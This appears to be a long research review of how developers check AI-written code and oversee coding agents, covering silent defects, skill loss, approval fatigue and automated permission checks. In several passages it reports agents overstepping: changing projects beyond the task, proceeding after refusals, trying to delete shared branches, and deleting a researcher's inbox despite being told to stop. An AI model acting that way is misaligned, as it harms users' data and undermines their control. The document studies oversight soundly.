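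People often take neat formatting, sensible names and a confident explanation as signs of a competent author. This is reasonable with a human colleague, because careless code is often untidy too. But an AI tool can produce tidy code whether or not the logic is right. One engineer in the study by Bappy and colleagues complained that the tool "says garbage very confidently" about functions that did not exist in the project. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 51 percent of developers found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

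A professional quoted in *Technostress in the Age of AI* said that reviewing code with subtle errors took longer than writing the feature from scratch. That person evidently kept checking, so plausible code can slow checking without stopping it. By contrast, many students in the experiment by White and colleagues accepted the chatbot's explanations of simple code without checking them, and checked only when the code was more complex. About a quarter read the explanations instead of the code.

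In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, the most direct test of presentation, comments that left out a condition made programmers more confident about AI-generated assertions but no more accurate. The experiment tested comments on single lines, and it measured confidence, not how long or how hard people checked. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would have to give developers the same defect in polished and in clumsy code.

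### Past success

A developer who has seen a tool succeed many times has less reason to expect an error in its next answer. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches any error. If the tool is wrong once in five changes, the developer finds one error per 25 minutes of checking. If it is wrong once in a hundred, each error takes more than eight hours to find. Checking less may then be appropriate reliance, at least for code where a mistake would do little harm.

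Greater reliability can lower detection of the remaining errors in two other ways. Developers who rarely find errors may pay less attention when they do check. Also, if a better tool stops making obvious mistakes, the ones it still makes will be harder to spot, and a developer who checks as carefully as before will catch a smaller share of them.

A lower detection rate does not necessarily mean more errors reach users. Suppose a tool makes ten mistakes in 100 changes and the developer catches six, so four get through. A better version makes six mistakes in the same number of changes. If the developer catches three, only three get through, even though the share caught has fallen from 60 to 50 percent. If the developer relaxes and catches only one, five get through, one more than with the original tool.

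When a tool's mistakes fall by half, users generally end up worse off only if the share that developers miss more than doubles. That may be impossible for silent defects, since participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues failed to fix 61 percent of them. If that rate were typical, halving the number of silent defects would mean that fewer got through even if nobody checked the code, as long as developers did not produce more code with the tool and the remaining defects were no more harmful.

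The experimental evidence that people check automation less after it has worked well comes mainly from automation other than code generation, and it is less direct than people often assume. In the 1993 flight-simulator experiment, people missed more malfunctions when the automation's catch rate was constant than when it varied, whether the constant rate was high or low, so the result is evidence about steadiness more than about high reliability. In the combat task, the less reliable aid led to more errors, but the total includes errors that the more reliable aid did not make.

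No experiment appears to have varied how often a coding tool is wrong and then measured what share of its errors developers catch. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gave only a weak hint that developers check more carefully after a visible failure and less carefully again after a success. In their interviews, one regular user of AI tools reported looking through little of an agent's work unless something went wrong. A better test would give one group of developers a long run of work from a tool that makes few errors and another group a long run from a tool that makes many, then compare how often each group catches the same defect.

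Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues examined agent-written pull requests on GitHub and found that more than half of those merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen toward 14 percent, about the same as for pull requests written by people. Coding agents improved over that period, so the share should have risen if the agents' success had simply made projects careless.

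However, Agarwal and colleagues also cite research by Yu and colleagues that followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real. A project may start to require a review of every agent-written change, while each reviewer gradually gives those changes less thought. The count also depends on who qualifies as a reviewer. For 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests, only the developer who had asked the agent for the change examined it. Only the author examined 21.5 percent of human-written ones.

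## Does experience protect developers, and does reliance weaken their skills?

Programming skill and having written the code themselves both give developers some protection against silent defects. Practice with AI tools does not seem to help. Relying on an assistant can keep developers from learning what they need to check its work. In a randomized trial, programmers who used AI while learning a new library understood it less well afterwards than those who learned without it. It is still unknown whether years of reliance make experienced developers worse at finding defects.

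### Programming skill

In the silent-defect experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants to rate their own Python before they started.

| Self-rated Python | People | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The trend was statistically significant (p = 0.041), but the top and bottom groups were very small. The beginners fixed two of their 12 defects, and one more fix would have raised their rate from 17 to 25 percent. Even the advanced programmers left six of their 14 defects unfixed. Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident, so they had little warning that the task was beyond their skill.

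Skill seems to affect how well people check more than which checks they choose. Among the scientists whose accounts O'Brien and colleagues analyzed, methods of checking varied little with programming experience, but trust did vary. Those with less than roughly four years of experience had more confidence in the AI tool than in themselves, while those with more had the reverse. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) cites a survey of 3,380 developers by Zakharov and colleagues that found a similar split. Experience did not predict whether people used AI, but veterans more often saw it as a junior colleague or a content generator, while the less experienced mainly saw it as a teacher. People are more likely to expect to correct a junior colleague's work than a teacher's.

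In the Gemini experiment by Jost and colleagues, people who had programmed for longer also wrote more secure code, and 11 Gemini users said they used their own knowledge to assess its suggestions. Better checking may explain part of the difference, but experienced developers would probably write more secure code without AI too.

### Knowledge of the code

A skilled programmer may still be unfamiliar with a particular piece of code. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured how much that matters with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java function by hand, produced another with a chat assistant, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then seeded four defects in each of the participant's two functions and five in a ready-made solution to the third. Defects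 included changing a plus sign to a minus or making a number off by one. Participants did not know about this test in advance.

| Code | Defects found | Time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with the assistant | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Participants knew less about code they had produced with an assistant than about code they had written themselves, but much more than about code they had not seen before. Memory explains part of the difference between handwritten and generated code. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59 percent of the defects they found in their handwritten function, compared with 34 percent in the generated one.

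The researchers put the defects into functions that had already passed their tests, and remembering the earlier version helps a developer notice a defect added later. Memory does not help if the assistant's first version was wrong, as with the last-day error in the discount function, because the developer then remembers the error as part of the code.

The assistant cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15, but participants did not obviously use the time they saved for extra checking. Screen recordings showed similar verification with and without the assistant. Ten people admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, including one who considered the work done once the tests passed.

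The experiment also measured skill separately from years of work. Each extra point of self-rated coding proficiency, on a five-point scale, was associated with 37 percent less time per defect found, while each extra year of professional experience was associated with about 5 percent more. This second figure is for people with equal self-rated proficiency, so it leaves out any skill gained over those years. It may also mean that veterans and students who give themselves the same rating are using different standards. Either way, job title and years of experience are weak guides to how well someone will find defects.

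### Practice with AI tools

There is little sign so far that experience with AI tools makes developers better at catching defects, though long use might teach them where the tools tend to fail. Dissanayake and colleagues found no association between experience with agents and fixing silent defects, and participants who often delegated multistep work to AI checked no more thoroughly than the rest. In an exploratory analysis of the generated functions, Oertel and colleagues found that people who rated themselves more proficient with AI took longer to find each defect, about a third longer for each point on the scale. The study had 35 participants, so that result could easily disappear in a larger one.

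People supervise coding agents differently as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites figures from the AI company Anthropic on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without permission prompts in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

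Resilient Cyber interprets this as a deliberate change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but some of the increase in interruptions may occur simply because users who have turned off permission prompts can no longer stop a bad action by refusing it and have to interrupt instead. People who reach 750 sessions also differ from those who give up after ten. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes other influences on how long agents work unattended, including more ambitious tasks and product improvements. The figures also do not show whether the interruptions caught the important mistakes.

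### Beginners and code they cannot explain

A beginner may accept code without understanding it because otherwise they would have no code at all. One participant in the silent-defect experiment recalled, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation", so they accepted the code and ran the test cases.

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who practice vibe coding, which means describing a program in ordinary language and judging the result mainly by running it. A third were professional developers, a third novices and a third people with no programming background. The three groups held similar views of the quality of generated code, including its tendency to look right while hiding deeper problems, but they handled it differently. About 45 percent of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, close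 to the 48 percent in Sonar's survey. Only non-developers said they never checked. Less experienced users were also more likely to respond to an error by prompting again instead of debugging, and they had more trouble understanding the code when it failed.

The experience groups were not clearly separated. Of the 96 people whose answers the researchers could match across two questionnaires, a quarter put themselves in a different experience category four weeks later. But the general pattern fits earlier work that Fawzy and colleagues cite, in which people without formal training often could not reliably detect errors in generated code, even after an explicit warning.

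Studies of students suggest that the type of tool matters too. Oertel and colleagues summarize an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students used either a coding agent or a chatbot. Students who built a website with the agent scored substantially lower on questions about the contents and purpose of their own code. Oertel and colleagues also cite Ahmad's analysis of 621 student diaries, which found that accepting code as a black box is one way gaps in understanding build up.

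Checking whether a student is paying attention is harder with a completion tool, because each decision takes a few seconds. Hutchison and colleagues built attention checks into their tool, Clover. The checks were seeded defects, one-line suggestions that were deliberately wrong for what the student was trying to do. For example, a student building a counter might need `count++`, which adds one, and see `count--`, which subtracts one. Students failed the check if they accepted the line and left it unchanged, and passed if they ignored, edited or deleted it.

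Fifty-five students in a first-year course had an hour to solve one Java problem, without knowing that some of the code suggestions were false. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the Tab key tended to fail more of the checks (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match). This correlation is less informative than it looks because the two measures overlap: a student who accepts nearly every suggestion will accept nearly all the false ones. A better measure of judgment would be how much more often a student accepts good suggestions than bad ones.

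Failing the checks was only weakly related to how well students did on the problem (−0.17). A student can accept a wrong line and fix it after a test fails, or notice every false suggestion and still fail to solve the problem. Students who ran their code more often tended to fail more checks, perhaps because some accepted lines quickly and relied on running the program to find mistakes.

### Learning a library with and without AI

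These studies mostly compare people who chose to rely on AI to different degrees, so weak programmers may rely on it more. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) avoided this problem by assigning people to work with or without AI. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

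Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, using the instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution if asked. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could and said a quiz would follow. Nobody could use AI for the quiz, which had 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts.

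Anthropic reports average quiz scores of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01), and the group without AI scored higher at every level of coding experience. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not significant, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second task.

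The widest gap was on debugging questions, which are the closest to checking generated code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI learned more because it had to get itself out of more trouble. The median participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and more of its errors concerned Trio itself. For example, a beginner with Trio might write the first of these lines when the program needs the second:

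```
trio.sleep(1)
await trio.sleep(1)
```

The first line prepares a one-second pause but never carries it out. A developer who writes it gets a warning, has to work out why, and learns what `await` does, while one who pastes in the second line may never notice `await` at all. The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers did not vary how many errors people encountered, and they did not plan the breakdown by question type in advance.

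How people used the assistant mattered a great deal. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or verify their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
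| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. Those who kept asking the assistant to fix or verify their code scored lowest and took the longest, so a developer can spend a lot of time checking code and still learn little if the assistant does the reasoning. Retyping generated code instead of pasting it had no notable benefit.

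These patterns do not prove that asking for explanations protects learning. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who could solve their own errors may have been better programmers from the start. The groups are also small, and the 86 percent figure comes from only two people.

### Does reliance erode the ability to supervise?

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automation takes away the practice operators need to step in when it fails. Applied to programming, the argument is that developers need coding skill to supervise an AI tool, but they get that skill by coding, which the tool now does for them. The more they rely on the tool, the less able they would be to tell when they shouldn't. The evidence is much better for the early steps of this argument than for the later ones.

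| Step in the argument | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects in generated code takes programming skill | More proficient people found more defects, or found them faster, in two experiments | Larger groups and measured skill instead of self-ratings |
| Developers build that skill by writing and debugging code | The group without AI met more errors and did better on debugging questions | An experiment that varies how much debugging people do |
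| Delegating the work reduces learning | The randomized trial with Trio | Learning over months, and with coding agents |
| Developers lose skills they already have | Personal accounts, such as one from a user whose coding skills were "getting rusty" | Repeated tests of the same developers over years |
| Weaker skills lead to more reliance and more missed defects | A survey of 299 students by Choudhuri and colleagues, which proposed such a cycle | Any study that follows the whole cycle |

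Shen and Tamkin's trial tested whether people acquired a new skill, not whether they lost one they had, though people often cite it as evidence that AI erodes skills. A senior developer who already understands asynchronous programming and has AI write the code is in a different position from someone learning it for the first time.

Outside programming, the evidence on how AI affects learning is mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without AI, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. It also describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. This gain was modest, and most of it remained a week later. People who had the assistant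 explain concepts gained the most. These results are consistent if learning depends on whether people still do the thinking, but the evidence for that also relies on comparing people who chose to use the tool differently.

To test the later steps, researchers would need to follow developers for a year or more and test them at intervals, without AI, on the same kind of seeded defects. A comparison group that doesn't use AI would be hard to find. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, some of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, about 35 percent in the first and 25 percent in the second, which had a stricter warning. Keeping developers from using AI for a year would be far harder at work, where using it is normal.

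### Could developers gain other skills instead?

Developers have given up skills before without becoming worse at their jobs. Few now write machine code, because compilers produce it reliably. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because remembering exact syntax matters less when a tool can supply it. On this view, supervising AI takes skills such as stating requirements precisely, choosing tests likely to reveal errors and knowing when to interrupt, which people can learn by supervising.

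Some evidence suggests that experience protects developers. Participants in the silent-defect experiment got better at recognizing defects after one round. Some developers also adapt without instruction. Of those Oertel and colleagues interviewed, seven now ask for smaller pieces of code, six spend extra time understanding what they get, and seven avoid AI for hobby projects or when learning something new.

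Teachers have begun to teach the supervision of AI as a separate subject. In *AgentForge* (2026), 37 software engineering students practiced planning, writing, reviewing and testing a repair, then watched AI agents continue from their decisions. Such exercises let beginners practice judging code before anyone depends on their judgment.

The reply's weak point is that it depends on feedback. The participants who improved between rounds had just seen which of their solutions were wrong. Developers at work seldom find out about the silent defects they have approved, or find out months later, when the failure is hard to connect to a particular check. This may be why experience with agents did not predict who caught the defects. Developers may also learn less from one another. Manuel Hoffmann, who studies open-source software, told Scientific American that AI leaves programmers with less need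 to interact, which, according to the article, could close off one way for newer programmers to improve.

New supervisory skills may not replace the old ones either. Some participants in the silent-defect experiment recognized a defect but could not repair it. They could have asked the agent to try again, but they would then have had to judge the new attempt too.

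## What happens when the developer only approves an agent's actions?

People approve almost everything a coding agent asks to do, including most of the dangerous things. In the largest experiment, paid testers refused a planted dangerous command only about one time in seven, and less often late in a session than early. Experienced users often stop approving individual actions and rely on stepping in when something goes wrong. They interrupt agents more than beginners do, but researchers who watched or interviewed developers found that many look away for much of the time an agent is working.

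### How approving a command differs from reviewing code

Suppose the online shop's developer asks an agent to fix the discount function. Along the way the agent requests permission to list some files, install a package and run the tests. Then a permission prompt shows this:

```
python scripts/reset_codes.py
```

The name suggests the script restores a set of made-up discount codes for testing. It might also wipe the codes that real customers hold, depending on which database it connects to, and the prompt doesn't show which one. The developer can find out by opening the script, but that takes a few minutes and pressing "allow" takes a second.

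If the script does wipe the customers' codes, the agent's finished code won't show it, and the repaired function may be flawless. A code reviewer can read, run and reread a fixed set of changes before the merge, but someone approving a command has to predict its effect, and the command runs as soon as they approve it.

The approval prompt usually gives the developer little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that uninformative prompts were a factor in 31. In one of these, a command to run a setup script looked routine, but approving it authorized whatever code the script contained.

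Developers may not know an agent's reasons for its actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Some interviewees could follow what an agent produced but not how it decided what to do or when to ask. In the survey, 63 percent doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed.

A yes or no also conveys little about what the developer wants. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed others too, which its permissions allowed but the task didn't call for. Another interviewee refused several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals.

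Developers who review code carefully do not seem to be more careful about approving an agent's actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, about half the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61 percent often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. This difference could be due to chance. Developers were most careful about letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files, which 21 percent often approved without close review. Thirty-six percent did so for internet access and connected tools.

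Developers who knew about the risks reported less careful review. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent said they often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps developers who approve actions freely run into more incidents. The figures also rely on developers' accounts of their own habits, and approving a familiar, harmless command without close review is not a mistake.

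### One dangerous command in a long session

To test whether people are paying attention, researchers have to see how they respond to a command they should refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced an automated replacement for most of Claude Code's permission prompts in August, reports the largest experiment of this kind.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

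Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. An automated check, in which a separate AI model examines a proposed action and blocks it if it looks destructive, irreversible or out of bounds, stopped 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that the check allowed. The rest of the split follows from those numbers:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
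|---|---|---|
| Check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

Testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5 percent of those it let through, so the commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Adding the testers' decisions to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

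Testers refused about 17 percent of the planted commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to prompts after answering many of them. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say how the vendor decided when the command would appear, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start.

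Fatigue also explains less of the result than the drop from 17 to 5 percent suggests. If all the testers had refused at the early rate, there would have been about 179 refusals instead of 143, and some 874 people would still have approved. Most testers were ready to approve a dangerous command before they had much chance to tire. They may not have read it, may have read it without seeing the danger, or may have understood it and reasonably assumed that a test environment held nothing worth protecting. The announcement includes no response times or interviews that could distinguish between these explanations.

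That last possibility is the main reason not to apply the 13.6 percent directly to working developers, who have their own projects to lose. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. With so many people, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. Because each person was tested on only one command, the results can't show whether the same people would miss the next one, or whether a single bad experience would make them more careful.

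Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in the announcement that made it the default, so it stood to gain if people did poorly. The comparison leaves out false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. An earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff. It also missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic concedes in the post that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

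The August announcement also compares the two modes in real work, but this evidence is weaker. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. A model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the work was. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they would also differ if the systems flagged more trivial things in one mode than in the other.

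### People who refused more often

A smaller experiment by an independent researcher had a very different result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

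The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the seven, over four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. They approved 94 percent of the actions the task required, so they were not refusing everything.

People with no software background probably did better than professional testers because their task was easier. The prompts described each action in everyday language, including the amount of money or the recipient. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third deserved a refusal, so anyone paying attention soon learned to expect some they should refuse. Judging the prompts was also the participants' only task, whereas a developer has other work to do and may go through hundreds of prompts without seeing one to refuse.

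Even so, approval depended heavily on how helpful an unrequested action sounded. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven approved a public post saying the user was traveling. An agent's dangerous command may also look like a helpful step. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project). The agent also tried to delete the copies on the shared server.

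### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and says a rate this high suggests that many people are clicking by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell. Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts a day and should refuse one in a thousand. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of them, which is more than the 97 percent Anthropic reports. Someone who approved every prompt without reading it would differ from the perfect reviewer on only one prompt every two working weeks.

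Anthropic contrasts the 3 percent of prompts that users refuse with the 39 percent of plans they reject when the agent proposes an approach before starting work. People probably read plans more closely, but they also have more reason to reject them, because a plan contains many choices and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a better version. A prompt concerns a single step that often follows from a plan the developer has already accepted. A developer who has agreed to let the agent repair the discount function has little reason to stop it from running the function's tests.

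Permission settings may be better evidence than approval clicks, because people change settings on purpose. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python. In practice, the second kind of rule permits nearly as much as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off.

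Approval fatigue can lead people to answer prompts without reading them or to get rid of the prompts. In a study of 16 people in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

Some broad permissions are sensible, though. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82 percent were more willing to grant a permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment, where a mistake can do little damage. Claude Code's usage figures don't show how many of the sessions without prompts ran in isolated environments.

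Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third admitted to having become less careful over time. Most said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so their attention was selective and not simply absent. One interviewee put the case against reading everything:

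> "every 10 seconds I have to click something"

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating a run of approvals as evidence of what a user prefers. Some tools use past decisions to predict what a user would allow. If the user was tired or running late when making those decisions, the tool will learn to repeat approvals the user gave without thinking.

In Yan's experiment, participants who saw fewer prompts did not give each one more attention. Another group of 35 participants set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. They saw about 11 prompts each and let through 60 percent of the actions that went beyond the task, while people who judged every action saw 18 prompts and let through 40 percent. Participants in the rules group had approved almost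 all of the actions they let through when asked about them. Setting the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test that explanation. Some participants also joined this group after random assignment had ended.

### Do experienced users watch instead?

If approving each step protects so little, developers may lose little by giving it up, provided they watch the agent and intervene when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that experienced users do this. It is the original source of the Claude Code figures in the previous section, including the rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 percent of turns. A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops.

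Anthropic concludes that experienced users have not given up oversight, and that regulators should not require a human to approve every action. The planted-command experiment gives some support to the second conclusion, since it suggests that required approvals may add little safety, but it does not show that watching the agent adds more.

The interruption figures can be read in several ways, because they depend on how often the agent goes wrong as well as on how closely people watch. The Decoder wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The increase was only four percentage points, but it nearly doubled the rate. In the other 91 percent of turns, someone may have been watching and seen nothing wrong, or nobody may have been there. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Among its own staff, interventions fell from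 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The reasons for interrupting matter more here than the number of interruptions. Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions and found that users were most often supplying missing technical context or corrections (32 percent). In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough to continue alone, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the requirements. The five common reasons listed did not include preventing damage, though some of the corrections may have prevented it. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues gave similar answers. Sixty-five percent had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive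 command.

Interviews suggest that developers rarely monitor an agent while it works. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) spoke to 17 developers who used agents regularly, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Monitoring is one of the four kinds of oversight they describe, along with setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent and reviewing the result. Most participants never made a point of reading the agent's account of its reasoning, and those who looked at it mostly glanced. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. When they tried to steer an agent back on course, they often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

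These developers had good reason not to watch the agent, because they split their work into small tasks that it finished quickly and that they could check afterwards. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents now work alone for longer, which makes watching them more tiring and mistakes found late harder to fix.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) saw more monitoring when they observed 19 experienced developers working with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes. The developers alternated between watching the agent and what several called waiting. While waiting, some planned work for another agent, and one said, "I just watch YouTube." Another read the agent's output for a while, did something else, and stopped the agent if a later glance showed that something was badly wrong. The developers may have watched more than usual because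 they were sharing their screens and thinking aloud for the researchers.

The same researchers then collected remarks about supervision from online discussions among developers. An initial sample of 30 threads contained 366 remarks about reviewing finished work and 204 about planning, but only 74 about waiting and 73 about monitoring. This pattern matches the interviews, though people don't write about activities in proportion to the time they spend on them.

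Attention also faded mid-task in *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026), a study in which four software engineers used an agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. All four were attentive while the agent planned, and three read the plan closely. While it wrote and ran the code, two looked around the room and another made the remark that became the paper's title. They checked that the final spreadsheet was correct but didn't check the code, and afterwards none of them could say how many functions it contained. The study had four participants, who hadn't chosen the task, and no comparison group, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

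The claim that experienced users move from approving to intervening is therefore about half right. They do approve fewer individual steps and interrupt agents. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69 percent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents, but 40 percent said they let agents run with little active monitoring, so at least some people do both. Developers seem to put much of the effort they save on approvals into the plan at the start and the result at the end.

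Reviewing only the plan and the finished code is sensible for an ordinary bug, since the developer can still check the code after the agent has finished. It doesn't help with the script that wipes the customers' discount codes. The plan said only that the agent would repair a function, the deletion took a second, and the finished code looks fine. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and did not stop when told to.

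Several of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed assumed that the agent had followed the plan. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. To check, a developer would need a record of the commands that ran, but only 20 percent of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

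## Which tools and working methods improve developers' checking?

The best evidence is for tools that make code easier to check. In one small experiment, programmers judged AI-generated code correctly 84 percent of the time when they first approved or rejected a couple of tests, compared with 40 percent without the tests. Most other tools have changed how fast people work, how much effort they report or how well they understand the code, but have not clearly helped them catch more errors. No experiment described here shows that a tool for supervising agents helps developers find more defects.

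| Intervention | How it might help | Effect on catching errors | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving tests | Cheaper checks | More correct judgments | Less reported effort |
| Showing values as the code runs | Cheaper checks | Fewer failures, but possibly by chance | Less reported effort on one of two tasks |
| Highlighting code likely to need editing | Directs attention | No significant difference | Faster work than with highlights on improbable code |
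| Mapping an agent's changes | Directs attention | Not measured | Lower trust, more mental demand |
| Forcing a pause for thought | More thinking | Less overreliance in one experiment outside programming | People dislike it |
| Design questions before coding | More thinking | Not measured directly | Fewer false beliefs about the finished code |

### When is a check worth the effort?

Earlier experiments mostly found that explaining an AI's answers did not reduce overreliance, although designers have often hoped it would. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues proposed that this is because people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, so an explanation helps only if it makes checking easier.

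The researchers tested this by changing the effort required and the reward. When the task was harder, people who saw explanations used them and overrelied less than people who saw only the AI's answer. People used the explanations less and overrelied more when the explanations were harder to understand. Paying a bonus for correct work also reduced overreliance. The researchers concluded that overreliance is at least partly "a strategic choice".

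By this account, the usual explanation of the discount function, "This function checks whether the code is still valid", is nearly useless because it is as hard to verify as the function itself. A developer could check "On May 31, a code whose last day is May 31 is rejected" against the shop's terms in seconds. An explanation that is easy to read but hard to verify may do harm, like the incomplete comments that made programmers more confident about faulty assertions.

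The effect of the bonus may not carry over to code, since performance pay made no significant difference in Bershadskyy's bug-finding experiment.

### Approving tests instead of comparing programs

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe a tool called TiCoder that finds a revealing input for the developer. It works as follows:

1. The developer describes a function in ordinary language.
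2. A language model writes several candidate programs and a set of possible tests.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and selects the test that divides them most evenly.
4. The developer says whether that test matches what they want. They can also answer that the function isn't meant to handle such an input.
5. TiCoder discards the candidates that contradict the answer, and repeats the last two steps if needed.
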